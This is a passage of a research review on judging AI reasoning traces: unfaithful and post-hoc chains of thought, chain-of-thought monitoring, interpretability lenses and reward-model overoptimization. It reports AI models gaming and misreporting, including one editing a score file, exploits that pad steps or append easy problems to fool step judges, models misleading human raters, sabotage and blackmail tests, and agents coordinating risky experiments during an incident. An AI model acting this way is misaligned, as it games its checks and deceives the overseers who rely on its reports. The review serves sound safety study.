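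Agreement between readers was also a poor guide to the right answer. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only about 40% of the time. A labelling project that treated high agreement as a sign of quality would have kept many wrong answers.

However, one question shows how narrow the test was. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A sensible reader would choose the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because deleting that remark changed how the model began its next sentence. Deleting the sentence with the distance changed nothing, presumably because the distance was also in the problem.

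The test therefore measured what caused the model to write a particular sentence at a particular moment, which a reader doesn't need to know to follow the argument. With randomness switched off, a tiny change in probability can also replace one sentence with another that was almost as likely. The low score is weak evidence that people misunderstand the mathematics in a trace, but much better evidence that they can't assign credit by reading. They would reward the sentence with the numbers and ignore the remark that changed what came next.

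The results also varied by model. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's, so a labeller who reads one model fairly well may do worse than chance on another.

### Long traces, and explanations that read too well

Readers also find raw traces tiring. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, ran four user studies with 25 people each. Every participant read five questions about which events overlapped in time, with answers and one type of reasoning:

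- raw traces from DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of those traces by another model, GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards
- short, correct traces that a program had built from the relevant facts

On a five-point scale, participants rated the raw traces 3.46 for being able to follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.84 for the program's traces. They rated the mental demand of reading the raw traces at 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the program's traces. Yet the raw traces were the best training material for three of the four small models tested, and the program's traces were among the worst. A developer who chose training examples because people found them clear could get a less accurate model.

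These ratings measure how clear the reasoning felt, not whether people understood the model. Participants rated the explanations 4.29 out of 5 for helping them see why the model had reached its conclusion, but DeepSeek-R1 had reached the conclusion and GPT-4o-mini had written the explanation later. Participants therefore took a different model's fluent account as insight into DeepSeek-R1.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which nine experienced users of reasoning models tried to find the errors in a trace and explain their causes. Several described long traces as repetitive and badly organised, and four said they couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. One began with the model's plan, another looked for key assumptions, and a third searched the passages where the model repeated itself.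 These different approaches would help explain why annotators disagree about where an error is. The sample is tiny, and all nine were between 21 and 31.

Chen and colleagues responded with a tool that divides a trace into sentences, draws the links between premises and conclusions, checks facts on the web, and passes logical steps to a formal solver. In interviews, 16 participants found it helpful. The tool deliberately flags a claim when web sources conflict or are missing, so people still have to dismiss false alarms.

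The links can also be wrong. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn traces from logic puzzles into maps of claims, then had a program check each claim against the puzzle. They inspected 200 of the machine-made inferences and found 75.5% fully correct, counting a single missing premise as an error. In the maps, longer traces contained more checking relative to the reasoning that supported the solution. A map could help a reader skip much of that checking, but the reader might then miss a check that the model got wrong.

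### Can a trained judge find the important steps?

Du and colleagues gave language models the same task that Levy's participants had failed, with more text and a better measure of importance. They asked four models to rate the importance of each step, then trained versions of those models on the rerun results. Important steps were rare. In mathematics traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model run without its extended reasoning mode, about 2% of steps were important.

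The table shows how often the trained judges were right about the 0.5% of steps they considered most important, on problems similar to their training data. The last column estimates the score a perfect judge would get, which is below 100% because the reruns that defined importance were noisy.

| Model's final answer | Judges' top picks that were consequential | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
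| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

When the answer was wrong, the judges' most confident picks were almost as good as they could be, but they reached about half of the ceiling on a broader measure that required finding more of the important steps. When the answer was right, they reached only 10–20% of the ceiling. Larger judges did little better after training.

One possible reason is that a mistake is easier to recognise than an insight. Another is that the small model often produced its wrong answer suddenly at the end, so a judge could score well by choosing the last step. Finding an important step in a failed attempt may therefore take less skill than it appears to.

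These findings undermine the idea that a judge can read a successful solution and tell which steps deserve the reward. They don't count against using judges to check correctness, since a step can be correct without being important. The evidence comes from small models and mathematics, though, and Du and colleagues expect their measure to be most informative on problems at the edge of a model's ability.

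Earlier researchers had put a hint into a question and found that models often followed it without mentioning it. Du and colleagues used the reruns to examine faithfulness in a similar way, adding a cue that favoured the less popular verdict to 100 moral dilemmas. The model agreed with the cue 95% of the time, compared with 37% when the cue was absent. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In most cases the cue had already settled the verdict, but the model still wrote a page of apparent deliberation.

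### Right answers with invalid traces

A correct answer is also weaker evidence of correct steps when problems are harder. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured this with iGSM, a collection of artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. A problem might state how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many organs of various types each manatee has, then ask for the number of organs per marsh. The program rejects a trace if it contains false arithmetic, an undefined name or a calculation that uses the wrong quantities.

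The researchers trained models about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested the models on longer problems, with 4,096 at each length.

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with invalid traces | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces had no visible fault in their arithmetic or notation, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have approved them. Almost all of these traces used the wrong quantity somewhere.

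The checker is stricter than many teachers. In the paper's example, a manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, so a trace that used the number of manatees in place of the number of glands would get the right total and still fail. Some correct answers may also be luck, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22 and a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. Neither effect explains why the invalid share rose so sharply with length. Nothing in the training gave the models a reason to hide anything, so the gap grew without any deception.

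These models are far smaller than current ones, so the 31.6% figure is weak evidence of how often a frontier model writes an invalid trace. The trend is more useful, because it means a developer who finds traces reliable on familiar problems can't assume they will be equally reliable on harder ones, where labels would be most valuable.

An outsider can also mistake a habit learned from training examples for planning. Models trained on iGSM usually calculate only the quantities they need, which earlier researchers had interpreted as planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that calculated every quantity, the share of traces with no unnecessary quantities fell from 99.9% to 40.2% on 15-operation problems. The original models had skipped unnecessary quantities largely because their training examples did.

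### Reasoning written after the answer

Some reasoning steps come too late to influence the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the text of each trace with the model's internal activations. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final stage to activations from an intermediate layer to get a probability for every token. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer's probability was above 0.3, then checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text.

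Across nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems, the two measures agreed at only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the internal signal had already settled and barely changed while the model kept writing.

The researchers replaced this late text to test whether it had any effect, and accuracy stayed almost the same. Stopping a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than stopping at a random step. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for the answer, though a reader would have found that hard to notice. Three language models that saw only the text mostly agreed with one another about the kind of mismatch in each case, but in 82% of the cases they inspected, they chose a different category from the one the internal signal indicated.

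The 61.9% figure averages results from very different tasks. Agreement was 91.4% for one model on formal logic puzzles and 4.4% for another on a planning task. The figure also measures timing. A person may see the answer to a sum at once and then write out a sound justification, and a check that finds no error wouldn't change the signal either. The text can still be correct and worth reading, even if it doesn't record how the answer was reached.

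The method tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model commits to a wrong one. A short answer such as "4" may also appear in the text before the model has reached a conclusion. Li and colleagues removed the answer's direction from the activations, which partly addressed the worry that the signal meant nothing. In the most sensitive case, this changed 55% of the model's answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although they reported the strongest effect among several settings.

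Training can change the kinds of mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its internal signal. Among models with 32 billion parameters, one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a smaller share of late, unnecessary steps than its ordinary counterpart (37.4% of mismatches against 57.6%), but a larger share of strong contradictions between text and internal signal (28.9% against 7.1%). A label designed to catch one kind of unfaithful step could miss a kind that becomes more common after training.

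### Why traces can still help a monitor

A monitor has an easier job than a step labeller, who must decide what every sentence did. The monitor only has to find evidence of misbehaviour somewhere in the trace, such as the phrase "Let's hack" that Korbak and colleagues cite.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to Puduppully and colleagues, the investigators read the agents' raw traces and reported that agents had coordinated and recruited other agents into risky experiments, and that one had considered sacrificing its own success for the group. It would have been much harder for the investigators to learn what that agent had considered from the commands alone.

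There is also reason to expect useful traces in dangerous cases. Du and colleagues cite Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. An agent that can't carry out a complicated attack without written reasoning has to put the relevant information in the text, and Emmons and colleagues concluded that models in that position struggle to evade monitors. By contrast, a model can follow a hint about a moral dilemma without writing anything.

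The iGSM experiments fit this distinction. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model to answer without a trace, it solved 87.6% of problems within the training range, most of which were short. At 15 operations, it solved only 24.7%, while a model with valid traces solved 98.8%. A monitor would learn little from the traces on short problems, since a model could solve most of them without one, but on long problems the trace helped the model reach the right answer.

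An invented example shows why imperfect traces can be enough. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains sabotage. The model mentions it in 60% of those attempts, and one honest trace in 1,000 contains something that looks like a mention. Then

$$P(\text{sabotage}\mid\text{mention})=\frac{0.001\times0.6}{0.001\times0.6+0.999\times0.001}\approx 0.38$$

A mention raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to 38%, which is easily enough to justify an investigation. A trace without a mention lowers it only to 0.04%. The monitor is valuable even though it misses four cases in ten, but a trace without a mention doesn't prove that no sabotage occurred. A step label used in training, however, has to be right both when it approves a step and when it penalizes one, because the model learns from both.

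Li and colleagues' results complicate the argument. They compared 35 combinations of model and task, and writing out the reasoning tended to help most where the text and the internal signal agreed least (a correlation of −0.42). One planning task accounted for much of the pattern, and a rank correlation was not significant. A trace could also contain all the information a monitor needs and still lag behind the model's internal commitment to an answer. Still, the correlation is a reason not to assume that a useful trace is transparent.

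### When the words stop meaning what they appear to mean

Emmons and colleagues' argument implies that a model that needs its trace must put useful information there, but not that people will be able to read it. A bilingual reader could still follow DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese. A model trained only on results could drift further from ordinary language, for example by shortening words into a private notation or using a familiar phrase for something unrelated to its usual meaning.

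Puduppully and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme version. They shuffled the tokens from the opening sentences of each training trace into one unreadable block and left the rest intact. The models learned to write such blocks, and none of their traces passed the checker.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy at 15 operations | Accuracy at 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid traces | 98.8% | 58.0% |
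| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Traces from unrelated problems | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 24.7% | 17.7% |

How readable a trace was gave little indication of how much it helped the model. When 30% of the sentences were shuffled, the trace was partly unreadable, but the model still did much better at 15 operations than without one. Traces from unrelated problems didn't help at all, although a casual reader would have found them perfectly fluent.

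The experiment shows that useful text can be unreadable, but because the researchers imposed this scrambling, it does not show that ordinary training will produce such text. Heavier shuffling also destroyed most of the benefit. If a model starts with human language and gets limited training, there may be no strong pressure for it to move away from that language.

Levy and colleagues' sprint question suggests a subtler form of drift. "Let me break this down" is ordinary English that a labeller would probably call neutral, but it changed what the model wrote next. In later work that Du and colleagues cite, Levy and others describe a trace as a computation's stored state, more like a program's working memory than a message to a reader. If they are right, a labeller can understand every word of a trace and still misjudge what it does.

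Causal tests work even when people can't read the trace, because a tester can delete a step without understanding it and run the model again. A developer could also rewrite the trace in plain language and let the model continue from that version. If accuracy fell, the original wording must have carried something that the rewrite lost. These tests can show that the text matters, but not whether an unreadable passage contains a clever calculation or a plan to deceive someone.

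### Reasoning without words

A model can also reason without writing anything, because some of its activations, which are vectors (lists of numbers), represent intermediate conclusions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) shows this in the company's own model, Claude. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8 without writing "spider". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

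In another experiment, researchers told Claude to copy out a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. The output contained only the copied sentence, so a labeller reading it would have found no arithmetic to label. Inside the model, however, patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared at successive layers.

These calculations are short, but the looped design that Fortune reported in GPT-6 Astra allows longer ones. If developers went further and let a model pass vectors instead of text from step to step, there would be no written steps for people to label. Developers would have to label results or find a way to read the vectors.

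### Could interpretability tools supply the labels?

The tool behind the Claude experiments is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced in July 2026. It finds the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to write, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate a matrix

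$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's activation vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the vector at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first vector would alter the second. The researchers average it over all such positions in 1,000 varied texts, so that the matrix captures a general tendency to mention something and not its role in a single passage. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's normal final stage:

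$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

"Norm" rescales the final-layer vector, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into a score for every token, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens that Li and colleagues used leaves out $J_\ell$, so it treats every layer as representing ideas in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues' correction makes earlier layers readable, though roughly the first third of the model remains noisy.

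The lens is attractive as a source of labels because, once the matrices exist, a program can read any activation without reruns, answer keys or human annotators. It also describes what the model is representing, which no label on the text can do. Some examples look like the labels that a safety team would want. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. As it typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". In a model that researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even when the visible answer looked unremarkable.

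But a list of words is not enough to judge a thought. The word "fake", for example, appeared when Claude read search results that somebody had planted to manipulate it. It also appeared in a test in which Claude had the chance to blackmail an executive, apparently because Claude had recognised that the situation was staged, and in the model trained for sabotage. A labelling program that penalised "fake" would punish a model for spotting a trick or noticing a test, as well as for planning a fraud. This is a version of Byrnes's first-person problem, because the developer needs to know whose deception the pattern refers to.

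The lens also misses a great deal. It detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and many ideas take several words. Anthropic estimates that the patterns it can detect make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity and represent a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those patterns, Claude named the wrong language but continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. Claude must therefore also have represented the language somewhere the replacement didn't reach. The lens might show nothing if a model cheated as automatically as it follows grammar.

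Supporters of this approach can reply that the part the lens can't read seems to handle simpler work. When the researchers suppressed the readable patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. A complicated plan would therefore probably leave some trace in the part the lens can read. This is more encouraging for monitoring elaborate schemes than simple dishonest habits.

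Gurnee and colleagues also found a way to influence silent thoughts without labelling them. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" began to appear in its internal states. Suppressing these new internal patterns removed most of the improvement. With this method, people would only have to judge the stated reflections, which are much easier to read than activations.

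### What it would take to trust such labels

A replacement test, like the one with the spider and the ant, is a good start because it shows that a pattern affects the result. For the edited score file, researchers could suppress "manipulation" and see whether the model still typed false figures. If it did, the pattern might only be the model's description of what it was doing, and a label based on it could disappear without any change in behaviour. When researchers suppressed the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail test, Claude sometimes did resort to blackmail, so its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test.

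Developers also need to know how often the labels are wrong, which they can't learn from individual examples. By the earlier formula for rare faults, they would need 59 independent cases with no misses to be 95% confident that a label catches at least 95% of deceptive plans. To be equally confident that fewer than one honest step in 10,000 triggers a false alarm, they would need about 30,000 honest steps without one. At a rate of one in 10,000, a run with 532 million steps would still produce about 53,000 false alarms, which people could check in about 440 hours at 30 seconds each.

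The honest steps take little work to check, because people need to examine only those that trigger an alarm. The 59 deceptive cases are harder, because somebody must know, without relying on the lens, that the model was deceiving and hadn't simply made a mistake. The cases also have to include ones where an honest model reads about deception, suspects it or writes fiction about it. Otherwise, the label may respond to the topic alone.

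Researchers can create known cases by planting a goal during training, as they did with the sabotaging model. But they would have to repeat the tests after further training, because the model's internal patterns can shift, as they could for Byrnes's thought assessors. A deliberately planted goal may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident, so a lens that passes every test on planted goals could still miss an unintended one.

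## Does a judge of thoughts survive being trained against?

A judge that wrongly approves 1% of bad steps would be excellent on a fixed test set. But among a billion bad steps it would wrongly approve ten million, and training makes the kinds of steps that get approved more common.

Imagine that the judge always approves one kind of bad step, such as a false claim that begins with "clearly", and rejects all the others. At first, this kind makes up 1% of bad steps. If each round of training doubles its odds relative to the other kinds, its share after $k$ rounds is

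$$\frac{2^k}{2^k+99}$$

This comes to 24% after five rounds and 91% after ten. The judge hasn't changed and would still reject 99% of the bad steps in the old test set, but it now approves about nine in ten of the bad steps that the model writes. The doubling is an invented assumption, and the calculation leaves out the good steps, which training also makes more common. Still, it shows why a test score on outputs collected in advance can't establish whether a judge will withstand training, which searches for outputs that the judge overrates.

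When this search goes too far, the judge's scores keep rising while the quality of the work falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of humans to compare 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a small judge and checked the results with the gold model. The judges scored whole responses instead of steps.

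The researchers measured how far the model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\qquad\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the optimised one, and $y$ is a response from $\pi$. The KL is 0 if nothing has changed. In the example above, the shift from 1% to 91% gives a KL of about 3.9.

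They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$, in which the judge picks one of $n$ responses. The gold score, relative to the starting model's, followed a different curve in each case:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the judge's errors cancel the improvement. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-$n$ score is 0.75 at $d=1$, peaks at 1 when $d=2$ (choosing from about 150 responses), and falls back to zero at $d=4$.

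Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after looking at up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it still held when they tried 60,000.

Larger judges moved the peak further out and made it higher. In reinforcement learning, $\beta$ fell as the judge grew but $\alpha$ stayed about the same, so a larger judge mainly helped by being harder to exploit. In the best-of-$n$ example, halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

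More labels also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many labels improved the judges, but training four times on the same labels did not. A 6-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same distance as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, which suggested that more capable models don't necessarily exploit a judge sooner. But the researchers warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge.

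### What later work has changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for labels. In their model, the improvement in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is how much the quality of responses varies, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer should therefore let a model move further only as fast as the logarithm of the number of labels grows.

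The best possible improvement grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Ignoring the constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the developer can allow twice the KL, but that improvement rises by only 41%. Doubling the improvement would take a trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on labels with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest judge. They used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted finished responses instead of training a model.

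A developer can't avoid the problem by removing the judge. Some methods train a model directly on preferences, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for response length didn't fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

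Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the most direct test of whether accurate judges are also useful for training other models, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They studied creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They trained judges of several sizes on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had learned from Reddit votes on stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing between two stories, and others gave only their choice.

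The reasoning judges were more accurate than the plain judges on the test set at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained against the plain judge reached a higher peak in the gold judge's ratings. Training against an unfinished reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better model than training against a later version with 82.3%. One model trained against a reasoning judge peaked at 803 rating points and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a model trained against the same judge before that judge had any special training.

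The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so these results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. The gold judge was a plain one from the same model family, so it may have favoured related models. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from models trained against the plain judge in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated model's stories opened with the same line, which a judge can't detect when it is shown only two stories at a time.

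The study also weakens the earlier reassurance about capable models. Against a reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter model peaked after about 320 training steps and an 8-billion-parameter model after about 130. Gao and colleagues measured distance instead of training steps, so the two findings are compatible, but a developer with a stronger model may have less time to notice the decline.

### Padding, empty steps and missing answers

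When a judge scores each step, a model can also exploit the number of steps. In the shop problem, with invented scores between −1 and 1, the judge might give 0.95 to harmless remarks such as "Let us consider the prices carefully."

| Attempt | Sum of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct steps at 0.9 each | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| A wrong third step (0.9, 0.9, −0.8, −0.2) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
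| The same wrong attempt plus eight remarks | 8.4 | −0.8 |
| Eight remarks and no answer | 7.6 | 0.95 |

If the reward is the sum of the scores, the padded wrong attempt gets the highest reward. Using the lowest score instead removes the benefit of padding, but in this example the attempt with no answer then does best.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two rules using a judge trained on PRM800K. In place of the usual total of a step's own and later scores, their alternative credits the step with

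$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the worst step. In the wrong attempt without padding, the first three steps get −0.8 and the fourth gets nothing. The two sound multiplications also lose out, as they do under outcome reward.

Training with the sum collapsed near the start. In one attempt that the researchers examined, the first three steps discussed the problem and the next six tried to solve it. The sum made the discussion more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, so the model was learning to discuss problems without solving them. Models trained with the minimum did about as well as models trained on checked answers, and needed only 30% as many training steps. The researchers still had to deal with responses with only one step or none.

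Gadetsky and colleagues then used the minimum rule with their label-free judge and its human-labelled counterpart. The two had been equally good at choosing among finished answers, but when the human-labelled judge supplied the reward, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed in fewer than 50 updates and a smaller one after several hundred. Both models finished training with the label-free judge and showed no sign of hacking. A third, general-purpose model eventually exploited both judges. The researchers haven't fully explained the difference, but human labels didn't make the judge robust in this case.

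ScalePRM, from Rahman and colleagues, is the best evidence that a judge can survive a complete training run. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times without seeing the answer, and a majority vote set each step's label. These labels matched the researchers' hand labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained on the labels then supplied the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests. The same model averaged 43.9% when the reward came from checking its answers instead.

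The lead looks real but modest. On two of the tests, which have 30 questions each, the lead was one question. Averaged over 16 attempts per problem, the scores were about 45% and 41%. Some of the advantage may come from the larger model that made the labels, since an answer key contains none of that model's knowledge.

The winning reward didn't use the individual step scores either. The judge wrote out a check of every step, but only its final yes or no counted. When the researchers did put step verdicts into the reward, or left the format of solutions unrestricted, the model found three exploits:

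- It added an unrelated problem that it could already solve to the end of its response. The judge marked the easy problem and gave full reward, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by requiring a single answer with nothing after it.
- It split simple operations into many steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training. Under this scheme, 40% of the reward was the share of steps marked correct, so a failed solution with one bad step in four earned 0.30 and one with a bad step in 40 earned 0.39.
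- It put the whole solution into one step. This happened under a scheme that divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so a single approved step earned the maximum.

The last two appeared when nothing in the reward penalised an unusual number of steps. With the right restrictions, training was stable, which suggests that DeepSeek-AI went too far in calling reward hacking inevitable. But each restriction deals with an exploit that somebody had already found. In mathematics, falling test accuracy shows that something is wrong, whereas an agent writing policy advice could pad its work for a long time before anyone noticed.

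### When people are the ones being fooled

Human raters can also become less accurate when a model trains on their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that after such training, people with limited time approved more of the models' mistakes, although the models had become little better at the tasks.

Gao and colleagues describe a second source of overoptimization, a gap between the labels people give and what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their own experiments can't show this effect, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

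Relying on people to correct the machines is harder if raters also make more mistakes as training goes on. Suppose raters wrongly approve 10% of bad steps at the start of training and 30% later. A new judge trained on the later labels will learn to make the same mistakes, and with ten times as many labels it will only reproduce them more precisely. New labels correct errors that the judge makes and people don't. To correct errors that people make too, a developer has to improve the labelling, for example by giving raters more time, a reference answer or a program that can test the claim.

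### What the remedies achieve, and how many labels they need

The usual remedy is to collect new human labels on the model's current outputs and retrain the judge, as Christiano and colleagues had to do in Pong. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ judges in succession each cover an equal part of the distance, the final score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

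Ten rounds of labels therefore add $2.3\beta d$ and a hundred rounds add $4.6\beta d$, so the next 90 rounds add only as much as the first ten. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing gains. However, Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, which may not hold once a model has learned to fool its raters.

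Aouad and colleagues' proof of the logarithmic limit assumes that the developer chooses which responses to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Labelling the current model's best-scoring outputs breaks that assumption, so the limit isn't an argument against new labels. New labels could be much more useful than the same number collected at the start, but nobody has measured how much more.

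A developer can also update the judge alongside the model using only outcome labels, as PRIME and RL-Tango do. Rahman and colleagues list published results for both. RL-Tango averages 49.5% on the five tests they give for it, compared with 48.9% for their own fixed judge and 45.2% for checked answers. PRIME averages 43.6% on all six tests, about the same as checked answers. These projects used different training data, so the comparison doesn't show that updating the judge helps.

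An updated judge also needs some outside information. Rahman and colleagues rewarded whichever answer was most common among a model's 16 attempts, a standard that changes with the model and needs no labels. This worked at first, but after 150 updates the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Checked answers can provide the outside information. Cheng and colleagues got their best model, which averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests, by adding an answer check for 10% of the problems to the judge's scores. But checking 10% is not always enough. When Gadetsky and colleagues used the same mixture with their human-labelled judge, the larger mathematics model still collapsed too quickly to evaluate, and the two other models also exploited the judge before training ended in at least one run. The checks can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues saw training collapse within five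 updates because a program had accepted long, repetitive responses as correct.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a penalty for moving away from the starting model had only the same effect as stopping early, making training settle at an earlier point on the same curve. Too strict a limit reduces the gains from training. When Raychev and colleagues cut a similar penalty to a fiftieth of its strength, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122.

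Limiting how far a model is trained against the judge doesn't require labels, but choosing the limit requires knowing when the quality of the model's thoughts peaks, and the judge's scores won't show this. If people label 2,400 random reasoning steps at each of ten points in training, they can detect a change of about three percentage points in the share of bad steps between any two points.

The table estimates the human work for a training set of 17,000 problems, as many as Rahman and colleagues used. It assumes that each new round of labels needs 2,000 comparisons, because Gao and colleagues' judges learned almost nothing from fewer. A modern judge might need less data.

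| Remedy | What people supply | Hours at 30 seconds a label | Hours at 16 minutes a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels in ten rounds | 20,000 comparisons | 167 | 5,333 |
| Judge updated alongside the model | 17,000 reference answers, no step labels | None if answers exist | None if answers exist |
| Answer checks on a tenth of problems | 1,700 reference answers, no step labels | None if answers exist | None if answers exist |
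| Stopping near the peak | 24,000 step labels | 200 | 6,400 |

Even at the pace of olympiad grading, the largest figure is only 3.2 annotator-years, while labelling every step of a large run would take thousands. Nobody can write reference answers for open-ended work, so only the first and last remedies are available there. Both depend on people who can still recognise a bad step after the model has trained on their approval.
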